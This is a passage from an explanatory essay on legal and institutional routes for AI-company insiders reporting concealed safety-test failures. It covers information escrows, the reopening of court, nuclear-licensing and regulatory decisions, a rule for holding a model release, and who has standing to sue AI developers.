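Some insiders keep quiet because they don't want to be the only accuser. An information escrow is meant to help them by holding a confidential report and releasing it only when a condition is met, usually the arrival of a matching report. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). The non-profit Callisto applied it to sexual assault at American universities. Victims can enter their attacker's name, and Callisto acts if another victim names the same person. Psst, a non-profit that supports technology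 workers, offers a similar service through an encrypted "safe", and its lawyers look for related deposits.

In the Bayesian example, the probability that the claim is true is 36% after one report and 74% after a second independent one. An escrow can bring those two reports together without either engineer having to come forward first. But both depositors have to state how they know. Otherwise the woman and her ex-colleague could trigger a match even though all she knows about the test came from him. Matching is also harder than at Callisto because engineers may describe the same omission in different words.

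Waiting can also be risky. If only three people saw the test, a second report may never come, while the model remains on sale. A deposit doesn't pause legal deadlines, and it probably isn't a protected report in California until it reaches a recipient named in the law. A good escrow would therefore let depositors choose a date to be asked whether they want to report alone. It would also have a lawyer receive the deposits, since federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to lawyers but not to non-profits in general.

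Other insiders hesitate because they aren't sure that what they saw was wrong. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which helps employees of AI companies ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The ex-colleague could ask whether a competent risk report would normally mention a safeguard that failed its first test and passed its second. If the expert said yes, the ex-colleague could explain in his report why the omission mattered, and if the answer was no, he might drop the matter or look for the second log.

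The expert's answer depends on the question. An insider who leaves out the second test will get the wrong advice, and one who includes too much detail may breach a confidentiality agreement or reveal who they are. An AI safety expert also can't advise on whether the law protects a report, so the ex-colleague should take the facts of his own case to a lawyer and ask the expert only the general question.

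## When a report can reopen a decision

Even if investigators confirm that the company in the invented case hid a failed test, its model stays on sale until someone with power over the release makes a new decision. The kind of decision being reopened determines who can reopen it and how much evidence they need.

| Closed decision | Who can reopen it | What they usually need |
|---|---|---|
| A company's release of a model | The company | Whatever its own policy requires, which may be nothing specific |
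| A regulator's approval or settlement | The regulator, sometimes through a court | A material change, a broken promise or false information from the company |
| A licence, such as one for a nuclear reactor | The licensing authority | Timely new evidence that would probably have changed the result |
| A court judgment | The court, normally at a party's request | New evidence or an opponent's fraud, within a year in federal court |

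In California there is often no official decision to reopen, because SB 53 lets developers release a model without anyone's approval. The attorney general can only investigate a possible violation. This helps people who report misconduct, since they don't have to meet a test for reopening a decision before he can act. But it also means there is no licence he could suspend, and SB 53 provides only for penalties. To get a model taken off the market, he would have to persuade a judge to issue an order under a more general law, such as the Unfair Competition Law he is using against OpenAI.

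### Court judgments

In federal court, Rule 60 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets the conditions for undoing a final judgment. A court can relieve only "a party or its legal representative", so an insider who has no part in the lawsuit must take the evidence to someone who does. Three provisions matter most for concealment:

- **Rule 60(b)(2)** covers new evidence that a party could not, with reasonable diligence, have found in time to ask for a new trial. That time is 28 days after the judgment.
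- **Rule 60(b)(3)** covers fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the opposing party.
- **Rule 60(d)(3)** preserves the court's power to set aside a judgment for "fraud on the court".

A party who relies on either of the first two provisions must file within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the judgment. A claim of fraud on the court has no fixed deadline.

Someone who lost a lawsuit can sometimes get a new trial without proving that evidence the other side hid would have changed the result. In *Rozier v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), a woman whose husband had died after a car fire lost her case against Ford, then learned that the company had withheld an internal report on fuel tank designs. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because Ford's conduct had kept her from presenting her case fully.

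The deadline is harder to avoid. Patrick Lenz asked a federal court to set aside a 2008 judgment in a dispute over access to government records. The judge treated one part of the request as a claim of fraud by the opponent and rejected it as too late. The judge rejected the other part, which alleged fraud on the court, partly because Lenz didn't prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld both rulings.

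Fraud on the court is also a narrow category. The First Circuit's *Geo. P. Reintjes Co. v. Riley Stoker Corp.* (1995) distinguishes it from "garden-variety fraud", and a witness's perjury is not enough unless a lawyer or another officer of the court took part. The Supreme Court found such a fraud in *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944). Hartford's lawyers had helped arrange an article that praised the company's glassmaking machine and that a union leader signed as his own work. Hartford then used the article to obtain a patent and win a patent case. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment in that case 12 years later.

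Suppose an AI company wins a federal lawsuit in March 2027 because its engineer testifies that a safeguard passed every test. If a colleague reveals in January 2028 that the engineer lied, the losing side has about two months left to ask the court to reopen the judgment. If the colleague waits until June, the losing side has to prove fraud on the court. The engineer's lie probably won't qualify, but a doctored log that the company's lawyer knowingly submitted might.

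California's own courts are stricter in that they generally won't reopen a final judgment on the ground that a witness lied or a party hid documents, reasoning that the other side could have exposed this at trial. An attorney general who loses an SB 53 case in state court because the company hid its test logs could therefore struggle to reopen it.

### The nuclear test

American developers of frontier AI do not need a licence, though some researchers have proposed one. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme modelled on aircraft certification. A regulator would authorize training, agree with the developer on safety requirements and the experiments to test them, and approve the model for release only if it met every requirement. Nuclear law is a good guide to how successfully an insider report might challenge such an approval.

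The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Motions to reopen* (2004), anyone who wants it to reopen the record of a closed licensing hearing must meet three conditions:

1. The motion is timely, although the presiding officer may consider an "exceptionally grave issue" that someone raises late.
2. It addresses a significant safety or environmental issue.
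3. It demonstrates that the new evidence would probably have led to a materially different result, or would do so now.

The motion needs affidavits (sworn written statements) from experts or from competent people who know the facts. If it relies on a confidential informant, the filer must name that person to the presiding officer, who decides the motion, and request an order keeping the name from the public.

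In several cases from the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked only whether the evidence *might* have changed the result, so the present wording is harder to satisfy. According to the NRC's *Practice and Procedure Digest* (2000), the supporting material must be "more than mere allegations" and must be evidence that would materially affect the decision. The person who files the motion also can't use the hearing process to demand documents that might support it, which is a serious obstacle if the company has the only copies.

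The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gives little weight to draft documents because their authors may revise them. That makes sense for an unfinished engineering study, but not for a draft risk report from which someone later deleted a failed test, because the draft may be the best evidence of the deletion.

### Allegations at Waterford

In the dispute over Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, an insider allegation was serious enough to investigate but too weak to reopen a licence. The NRC's Office of Investigations was examining claims that the reactor's owner had falsified records and harassed quality-assurance staff. Two citizens' groups argued that the investigations showed the managers lacked integrity, and asked the NRC to reopen the hearing record.

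The NRC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Oystershell Alliance v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). The court reasoned that "the mere fact of an investigation proves nothing about the matters under scrutiny". Investigators look into possible violations, many of which turn out not to have happened. But the groups were in a difficult position, because the office could not disclose its confidential findings to them. An NRC appeal board had found that it lacked the information to decide the question and had referred it to the commissioners.

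The NRC could turn down the motion without ignoring the claims because it handles allegations separately from licensing hearings. Anyone can submit an allegation, which the agency defines as an unverified claim, and can do so anonymously. A review board assesses how serious it is and assigns the follow-up, normally within 30 days. Inspectors usually examine technical claims, and the Office of Investigations examines claims of deliberate wrongdoing.

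If investigators substantiate an allegation, their findings can supply the evidence that a motion to reopen would otherwise lack. Even without a motion, the NRC can suspend a licence immediately if public safety requires it, and federal law lets it revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application.

### Falsified tests at Three Mile Island

This separation works less well if the investigation stalls. Unit 2, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had a severe accident in March 1979. The NRC then kept Unit 1 shut until it decided whether a restart would be safe, which depended partly on whether the managers were honest and competent.

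That May, a former Unit 2 operator named Harold Hartman told NRC investigators that staff had falsified leak tests for months before the accident. Operators had to begin shutting the reactor down if unexplained leakage from the cooling system stayed above one gallon a minute. Hartman said they threw away bad results and repeated the test until it passed, sometimes adding water or hydrogen without recording it.

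The NRC referred the matter to the Justice Department in April 1980 and stopped its own inquiry. In 1981 a licensing board found no remaining deficiencies in the management, but made this finding subject to the criminal investigation. Two years later the investigation still had no outcome. NRC staff wanted to wait longer, but an appeal board reopened the record on August 31, 1983. *TMI-1 Restart*, by NRC lawyer Jay Gutierrez (1983), summarizes the decision and attaches the board's opinion.

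The board had sworn, first-hand testimony that Hartman had given in a related lawsuit, and other material was generally consistent with it. The board thought waiting for an investigation that should have ended three years earlier could leave everyone back at "square one".

The plant's owner argued that the motion came too late because Hartman had told his story on television in 1980. But the owner had hired a law firm to examine Hartman's claims and received its report in September 1980, then did not give the report to the other parties until spring 1983. As Gutierrez's copy of the opinion shows, the board rejected the owner's argument mainly because NRC staff had discouraged anyone from pursuing the claims during the criminal inquiry.

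The NRC's commissioners halted the new hearing before it began and reversed the board's decision in February 1985. They concluded that Hartman's account no longer affected the safety of Unit 1, because a new company with largely new managers would run the reactor. They weren't rejecting the account itself, since the plant's former operating company had already pleaded guilty to falsifying the tests. They also barred the former Unit 2 operators and several managers from responsible jobs at Unit 1 without NRC approval, and opened a separate proceeding on whether to discipline individuals.

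A divided federal appeals court upheld this approach. Judge Stapleton (1985) wrote for the majority in *In re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc.* that more delay would be justified only if the falsification still mattered to Unit 1's safety. A dissenting judge argued that such serious charges of management misconduct required full public disclosure (the dissent also appears under the title *Aamodt v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

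The majority was probably right about the restart, since the NRC had examined the people who would run Unit 1. But the dissent had a good point about disclosure, because a public hearing could have tested the assurance that the remaining managers knew nothing. Without one, the public had to accept that assurance from investigators. A similar problem could arise at an AI company that repairs a safeguard after hiding its failure. The repair may remove the reason to withdraw the model, but it doesn't establish who hid the test.

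### Approvals and settlements

Regulators can often reopen an approval that a company obtained with false information, but they may have no good reason to if the truth wouldn't have changed their decision. The company can still deserve punishment for the deception. In 2014 the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp after Facebook said it couldn't reliably match user accounts across the two services. The Commission found in 2017 that Facebook staff had known this was possible and fined the company €110 million. It left the approval in place because it would have approved the purchase anyway.

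OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is the closest thing to an official approval in its recent history. The company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. They obtained several safety conditions:

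- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business.

Jennings also secured advance notice of significant changes in governance, and Bonta said his office would monitor OpenAI closely. Both offices kept their ordinary powers over charitable assets, but the conditions they announced don't include a test for when to reopen the approval. Elon Musk separately challenged the restructuring in court.

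If an insider report showed that OpenAI had lied to the attorneys general about the committee's powers, it would undermine their reason for accepting the restructuring. If it showed that executives had hidden a later test from the committee, it would be evidence that OpenAI was breaking a promise. Enforcing the promise would be much easier than reversing the restructuring, because investors have since bought shares in the new company.

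### The company's decision to release

A company can reconsider its own release at any time, without affidavits or a deadline, but it may have no obligation to. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy has no test for pausing or withdrawing a model. The policy's safety track covers decisions that managers have already made, so staff can use it to question a past release. But in the policy, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, sound reasons and a meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

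That advice is sensible for a difference of opinion but less useful if someone withheld a test result from the people debating the release, because they may have reasoned well from false information. A better policy would require a new decision whenever an investigation finds that the original decision-makers lacked a material safety result.

OpenAI's Compliance team can take a concern to the Safety and Security Committee, which now has the power to halt a release. It is less clear whether that power extends to a model that customers already use. Compliance also decides whether to involve the committee, so a report might never reach anyone who can stop the model.

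Anthropic promises "proportionate corrective action" if it substantiates a report under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Withdrawing a model could be proportionate, but so could correcting the risk report or retraining staff. The reporting rules don't require a hold while the company investigates.

In the EU, a company's decision isn't always final. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

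The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an AI Office evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't attach that condition to withdrawing a model, which must generally be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law's principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from removing a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better safeguard. An insider report could lead the AI Office to evaluate a model, but it would rarely justify a withdrawal by itself.

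A provider can also settle the matter by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't specify when the Commission may reopen such a settlement. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lists three reasons for reopening one: the facts have changed materially, the company has broken its commitments, or it gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. These reasons would also work well for AI models, because insiders are particularly likely to know that a company misled the regulator during negotiations.

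### Finality or concealment

People who want strong protection for closed decisions argue that an untested allegation should never reopen one. Others may have relied on the decision for years. A hospital that has built its records system on an AI model could harm patients if it suddenly lost the model. Endless challenges are also a danger. The NRC expected the Three Mile Island hearings to last 60 days, but they took 155, and Stapleton notes that the record grew to more than 100,000 pages. Unit 1 stayed shut for about six years.

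The opposing argument is that finality rewards concealment. If a company hides a test for long enough, deadlines pass, customers come to depend on the model and witnesses leave. Outsiders then need strong evidence to reopen the decision, which the company holds. At Three Mile Island, the owner held a relevant report for more than two years before giving it to its opponents, then complained days later that they were late.

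It is unfair for a company to benefit from a delay it caused, although supporters of finality are right that an allegation isn't a finding. The NRC judges timeliness from the discovery of the new issue, according to its digest, whereas Rule 60's one-year limit runs from the judgment. The NRC's approach suits concealed misconduct better, since nobody can challenge a hidden test before learning it exists.

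A middle course is to refer an allegation to investigators at once, reopen the decision only on their findings, and hold the release in the meantime if the harm would be irreversible. The NRC did roughly this at Waterford, though it ordered no hold because it judged that the reactor could run safely while the motions were pending. The main weakness of this approach, as Three Mile Island showed, is that findings may take years. The investigation therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which whoever made the decision should hear the available evidence directly. If a company's managers are accused of the concealment, their own findings shouldn't be enough to keep the decision closed.

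How reversible the harm is depends partly on how the company releases the model. The company can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. An allegation that arrives the day before the weights are released is therefore a much stronger reason to delay than the same allegation about a chatbot the company can restrict later.

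### When to hold a release

The NRC had a written version of this judgment for new reactors. As the D.C. Circuit recounts in the Waterford case, the commissioners had to consider how grave the issue was, how likely it was that the licensing board had decided it wrongly, how far operating the reactor in the meantime would prejudice a correct decision, and other public interests. A simple rule combines much the same considerations:

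hold if probability × harm prevented > cost of delay

The probability is the chance that the allegation is true. The harm is what the hold would prevent if the allegation is true, and the cost includes losses to users and to the company. The three numbers below are invented, with harm and cost in the same units.

| Situation | Probability | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
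| An engineer reports a hidden failure | 36% | 100 | 10 | 36 is more than 10, so hold |
| Someone repeats a vague rumor | 5% | 100 | 10 | 5 is less than 10, so don't hold |
| An engineer reports it, but a later withdrawal would still prevent most of the harm | 36% | 20 | 10 | 7.2 is less than 10, so don't hold |
| Someone repeats a vague rumor, and the company can restrict just the risky feature | 5% | 80 | 2 | 4 is more than 2, so restrict the feature |

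The 36% comes from the earlier calculation for one engineer's report. With a harm of 100 and a loss of 10 from holding, a hold is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 10%. The last two rows show that a credible report may not justify a hold if waiting does little damage, and that a weak one may justify a minor precaution.

The company should also review a hold as evidence arrives. With the same harm and cost, it should continue the hold if the test log shows the failure, which raised the probability to about 91% in the earlier example. It should lift the hold if a clean log lowers the probability to 6%. But if the people hiding the test might also have altered the log, a clean one leaves the probability at about 24%, and the company should continue the hold until someone checks a backup copy. Securing the logs early can therefore shorten a hold as well as help the investigation.

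The rule doesn't help with estimating the harm, which is often the hardest part. Two honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten about the damage a faulty bioweapons safeguard might do. Writing the estimates down is still useful, because they can then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If one estimates the harm at 100 and the other at 1,000, both should support a hold at 36%.

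### How rivals could abuse a hold

A competitor could gain a great deal from a month's delay to another company's model. It might encourage a disgruntled employee to make an allegation just before the launch, or send several anonymous reports repeating the same rumor. It could also exaggerate the harm. If someone claims that a release could cause a million units of damage, the rule favors a hold at a cost of 10 units even if the probability of that damage is one in 50,000.

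False reports would also weaken genuine ones. The 36% figure is based on the assumption that engineers make such a report in only 10% of the situations where the claim is false. If rivals' campaigns raised that share to 60%, the same 1,000 situations would produce 50 correct reports and 540 false ones, and the probability that a report was correct would fall to about 8%. Even an honest engineer's report would then no longer justify the hold.

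The accused company can also abuse the rule by overstating the harm from delay and insisting that nothing irreversible could happen, and it has a strong incentive to do both.

An independent investigator should therefore estimate the harm and the cost, count copied reports as one, and ask how each person knows what they claim. A hold should expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless new evidence justifies an extension. For longer holds, the NRC's treatment of confidential informants is also worth copying. An official would learn who the source was and could check for links to a competitor, but the company and the public would not get the name. Only people who knowingly make false reports should face a penalty, because penalizing honest mistakes would keep genuine reporters silent.

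A rival's motives don't determine whether its claim is true. A competitor that wants to delay a launch may still pass on a real test log. An investigator should check the log's authenticity more carefully because of that motive, then judge the result on its merits.

### Reopening the release in the invented case

The woman's report is enough for the attorney general to start asking questions, but it wouldn't meet a reopening test like the nuclear one. She can't give an affidavit about the safeguard because she didn't see it fail. Her ex-colleague could if he tested it himself. He would also have to show that the result raised a significant safety issue and would probably have changed the outcome, as the nuclear test requires.

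No one in California has approved the model, so the attorney general doesn't need to meet that test. He should ask the company to preserve and produce the test logs, and contact the ex-colleague if the woman has permission to name him. The company should then decide whether to restrict the model while it finds the records.

If the safeguard was meant to block help with bioweapons, the harm might be 100. Withdrawing the model could now mean a loss of 40 instead of 10, because customers already rely on it. Even at 36%, a full withdrawal wouldn't be worthwhile. A stricter filter on biology questions might prevent most of the same harm with a loss of 2, so the company should switch it on at once. The company can wait for the logs if the safeguard was meant to block rude language.

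If the logs show that the safeguard failed and never passed a later test, the company should show the result to the people who approved the release and have them decide again, without anyone who helped to hide it. If the company refuses and sells the model in the EU, the ex-colleague's report and the logs would give the AI Office good reason to evaluate the model. The Commission could then use Article 93 to request that the company improve the safeguard or withdraw the model.

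If engineers had repaired the safeguard before the release, there would be little reason to withdraw the model. The attorney general could still investigate the risk report, because a company may mislead the public about how it tested a model even if the model is safe.

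## Who can go to court if nobody acts

If the attorney general never acts on the report in the invented case, the woman who sent it can't sue the company in his place. Courts generally hear claims only from people who were harmed by the conduct or who have a right to sue under a specific law, and knowing about a hidden test doesn't put her in either group. An employee who loses a job for reporting can sue over the retaliation. Most other routes to court are open to donors, investors, customers and the government, so an insider has to be one of these or help someone who is.

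### Injury, causation and redress

Anyone who sues in federal court must meet the test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). They must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling in their favour is likely to remedy it. If a faulty safeguard lets someone make a toxin, a person poisoned by it may be able to meet this test. A former evaluator who only knows that the safeguard failed cannot, because the failure has hurt her no more than anyone else.

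A defendant's violation of a law doesn't by itself give someone standing to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could seek damages over the flags.

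*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is closer to a suit over SB 53. A steel company had failed for years to file reports that federal law required on its hazardous chemicals, and filed them only after an environmental group threatened to sue. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing because the fines would have gone to the US Treasury, so they would not have repaired any harm to the group. Someone who sued an AI company over a late incident report would have the same problem.

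A plaintiff could reply that withholding information is itself an injury. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), but the voters in that case wanted records of a lobbying group's political spending to help them decide how to vote. The woman in the invented case already knows about the test, and a stranger would have to explain why they needed the result.

These limits don't bind California's courts, so the state could have let anyone enforce SB 53, but it chose not to. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the only private claim the act creates is a covered employee's claim for retaliation. However, the act doesn't forbid people from using a violation as part of a claim under another law.

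### Donors and Musk v. OpenAI

Charity law normally leaves lawsuits over a nonprofit's mission to the state attorney general. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, explains how California relaxed that rule. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, which is property that the recipient must use for the charitable purpose it was given for. The state's Supreme Court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue, though it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. In 2005 an appeals court extended the right to sue to a donor who had given UCLA's foundation money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that the foundation had not filled the post with a qualified person.

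Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets a charity's officers and directors sue, but gives ordinary employees no such right. The attorney general can authorize someone else to bring the case. An employee could ask for that permission, but the decision would rest with the same office that had failed to act.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that he had given it on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, and that its leaders had broken both conditions. Fortune (2025) explained that he would have standing only if his gifts had created a trust. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called whether they had a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

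OpenAI then tried to end the case before trial. It argued that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given the money through intermediaries. Some went through donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a gift and let the donor recommend where it goes. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. She found that a donor who creates a trust has a special interest in its purpose, and that Musk had kept and used his right to recommend OpenAI. She left the question of whether he had attached the two conditions for trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

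On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The trial therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise. Musk had three years to sue, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021, and he didn't file until August 2024. He had wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. He said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

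Musk normally can't appeal until the court has also dealt with his remaining claims, which mainly concern competition law. In July the judge appointed a mediator for those claims, MLex (2026) reported. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal sooner. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reported in October that the court had not entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. The ruling on donors' standing is therefore one trial judge's view, which no appeals court has reviewed in this case.

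An employee who tells a donor about a broken promise supplies evidence but may also start the time limit for suing.

### Shareholders

Investors may be able to sue a publicly traded AI developer that lies about safety. To win under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that they lost money because of it. A specific claim such as "the safeguard passed every test" can count as a false statement, but "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague.

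Reliance and loss are often the hardest parts to prove. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors in 2022 with two posts about his planned takeover. The judge upheld the finding on one of them, which said the deal was "temporarily on hold". Twitter's shares fell 9.7% on the day of that post. In an appeal brief filed on November 23, Musk's lawyers deny that the post caused the investors' losses and question whether each investor relied on it (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026)). An AI company would probably make the same arguments. If its share price barely moves when the public learns of a hidden test, shareholders will struggle to prove a loss.

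In these lawsuits, federal law generally stops shareholders from demanding company documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so their lawyers look for former employees who can describe what happened. In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers California required complaints that rely on unnamed witnesses to explain how those witnesses knew what they reported. A witness's account can include hearsay, but that can make it too unreliable to support the complaint.

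Many insiders own shares, but a former employee who simply kept her stock can't use Rule 10b-5, which protects only people who bought or sold. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, she may be able to inspect certain board records by showing a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, unless she has waived that right. The records could support a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) against the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

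### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act is the best route for an insider who has lost nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that private people who sue under the Act, called relators, have standing because the fraud injured the government, which has in effect assigned them part of its claim.

Judge Branch (2026) describes the procedure in an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The relator, the private person who sues on the government's behalf, files the complaint under seal for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. A losing defendant pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the relator can receive up to 30% of the proceeds.

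The fraud has to involve federal money. Suppose an AI company tells the Defense Department that a model passed a safeguard test, knowing that it failed, and then sends a bill. That could be a false claim if the test mattered to the decision to pay. Hiding the failure only from the public would not be a false claim.

A relator usually can't sue over allegations that are substantially the same as ones already made public. The D.C. Circuit explained in 2025 that this prevents people from profiting from information the government already has. There is an exception for an "original source". According to National Law Review's *Pair of D.C. Circuit Opinions Clarify the "Original Source" Exception* (2025), a relator can qualify by telling the government before the information becomes public, or by having independent knowledge that materially adds to it. If a newspaper has reported that a model failed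 a test, an engineer can't build a case on the article alone. She might qualify if she knows which manager told the Defense Department, two days later, that the model had passed. Because an interview can make allegations public, an insider who is also considering a lawsuit has reason to see a lawyer first.

A relator's knowledge can be second-hand, but Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules requires the complaint to describe the fraud in detail, normally including who made the false claim, when, to whom and why it was false. In *Ebeid v. Lungwitz* (2010), the appeals court that covers California required details of the scheme and reliable signs that the defendant had submitted false bills, but not examples of the bills themselves. Relators can rely partly on what a colleague told them if they also give the facts that make it believable. For example, naming the test, the contract and the officer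 who signed the certificate might be enough, but a friend's bare claim that the company lied to the Pentagon would fail.

The government can also end the case. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported problems at the sites to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the day she contacted the agency. Her lawsuit alleged, among other things, that Pfizer had given the agency fabricated or manipulated data. The government first left her to pursue the case alone, then stepped in to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. On November 13, 2026, the appeals court that covers Texas upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Willett (2026). An administration that relied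 on an AI model for defence might likewise not want a whistleblower demanding the model's test records.

Some defendants argue that the Constitution doesn't allow relators, private people who sue on the government's behalf. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several other companies in 2019, alleging that they sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare. A federal judge in Florida dismissed her case in September 2024, ruling that relators are officers of the United States and that nobody had properly appointed her. The appeals court overturned that ruling on September 1, 2026. Judge Branch reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role ends with the case. The trial judge must now consider the two remaining arguments, that relators exercise power the Constitution gives to the president alone and that the president has too little control over them.

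At least three Supreme Court justices have expressed concern about the relator provisions, and the Court needs four votes to hear a case, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026). For now, relators can still sue. They filed nearly 1,300 cases in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before.

### The Public Citizen suit

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They claim the companies have broken California's Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Meta declined to comment and the others did not immediately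 respond (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

Bonta is using the same law against OpenAI, but a private plaintiff can sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California voters added this requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64. Before then anyone could sue, and some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations.

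The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. This may be enough to give them standing in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve a mission that the group already had, and work on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The nonprofits will therefore need records of, for example, the hours their staff spent helping people whom AI systems had harmed. They would have had more trouble in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group can't create standing by spending money to oppose something.

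Even if the nonprofits have standing, they must persuade a judge to halt much of an industry, partly because of harms that haven't happened yet. A customer might have an easier case. California courts often let plaintiffs base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. A business that bought access to a model because of a misleading risk report could claim that it lost money because of a violation of SB 53. It could ask for a refund and a corrected report, but not for penalties. The AI company would answer that the Legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general, and it isn't clear who would win.

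### Helping with someone else's case

An insider who lacks standing can give evidence to someone who has standing. One way is a declaration, a written statement signed under penalty of perjury. A judge deciding whether a case needs a trial will normally consider only what the witness knows personally. Judges are often more willing to consider second-hand evidence when someone urgently requests a temporary order. For example, Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the Hindustan Times reported that the request was still pending in November. A declaration from someone who had seen OpenAI hide a test could be important in that case.

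A party to a lawsuit can also subpoena an insider to testify. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering, though the company can ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public record. A subpoena may suit an insider who is willing to talk but afraid of breaking a contract. Sutskever's and Murati's accounts of Altman's removal became public through Musk's lawsuit, not through any whistleblower channel.

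Insiders can also support one side by asking to file a friend-of-the-court brief, though this doesn't let them demand documents, question witnesses or appeal. Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked to file one in Musk's case in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used it to recruit staff. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The brief may have added to the pressure, but it is hard to tell how much.

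### Should private people be able to sue over concealed risks?

The main argument for a private right to sue is that public officials may do nothing and never explain why. For example, nobody outside Bonta's office knows whether it investigated the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI. Private lawsuits can also recover large sums. The US Justice Department credited relators' cases with more than $2.4 billion of the roughly $2.9 billion it recovered under the False Claims Act in the 2024 fiscal year.

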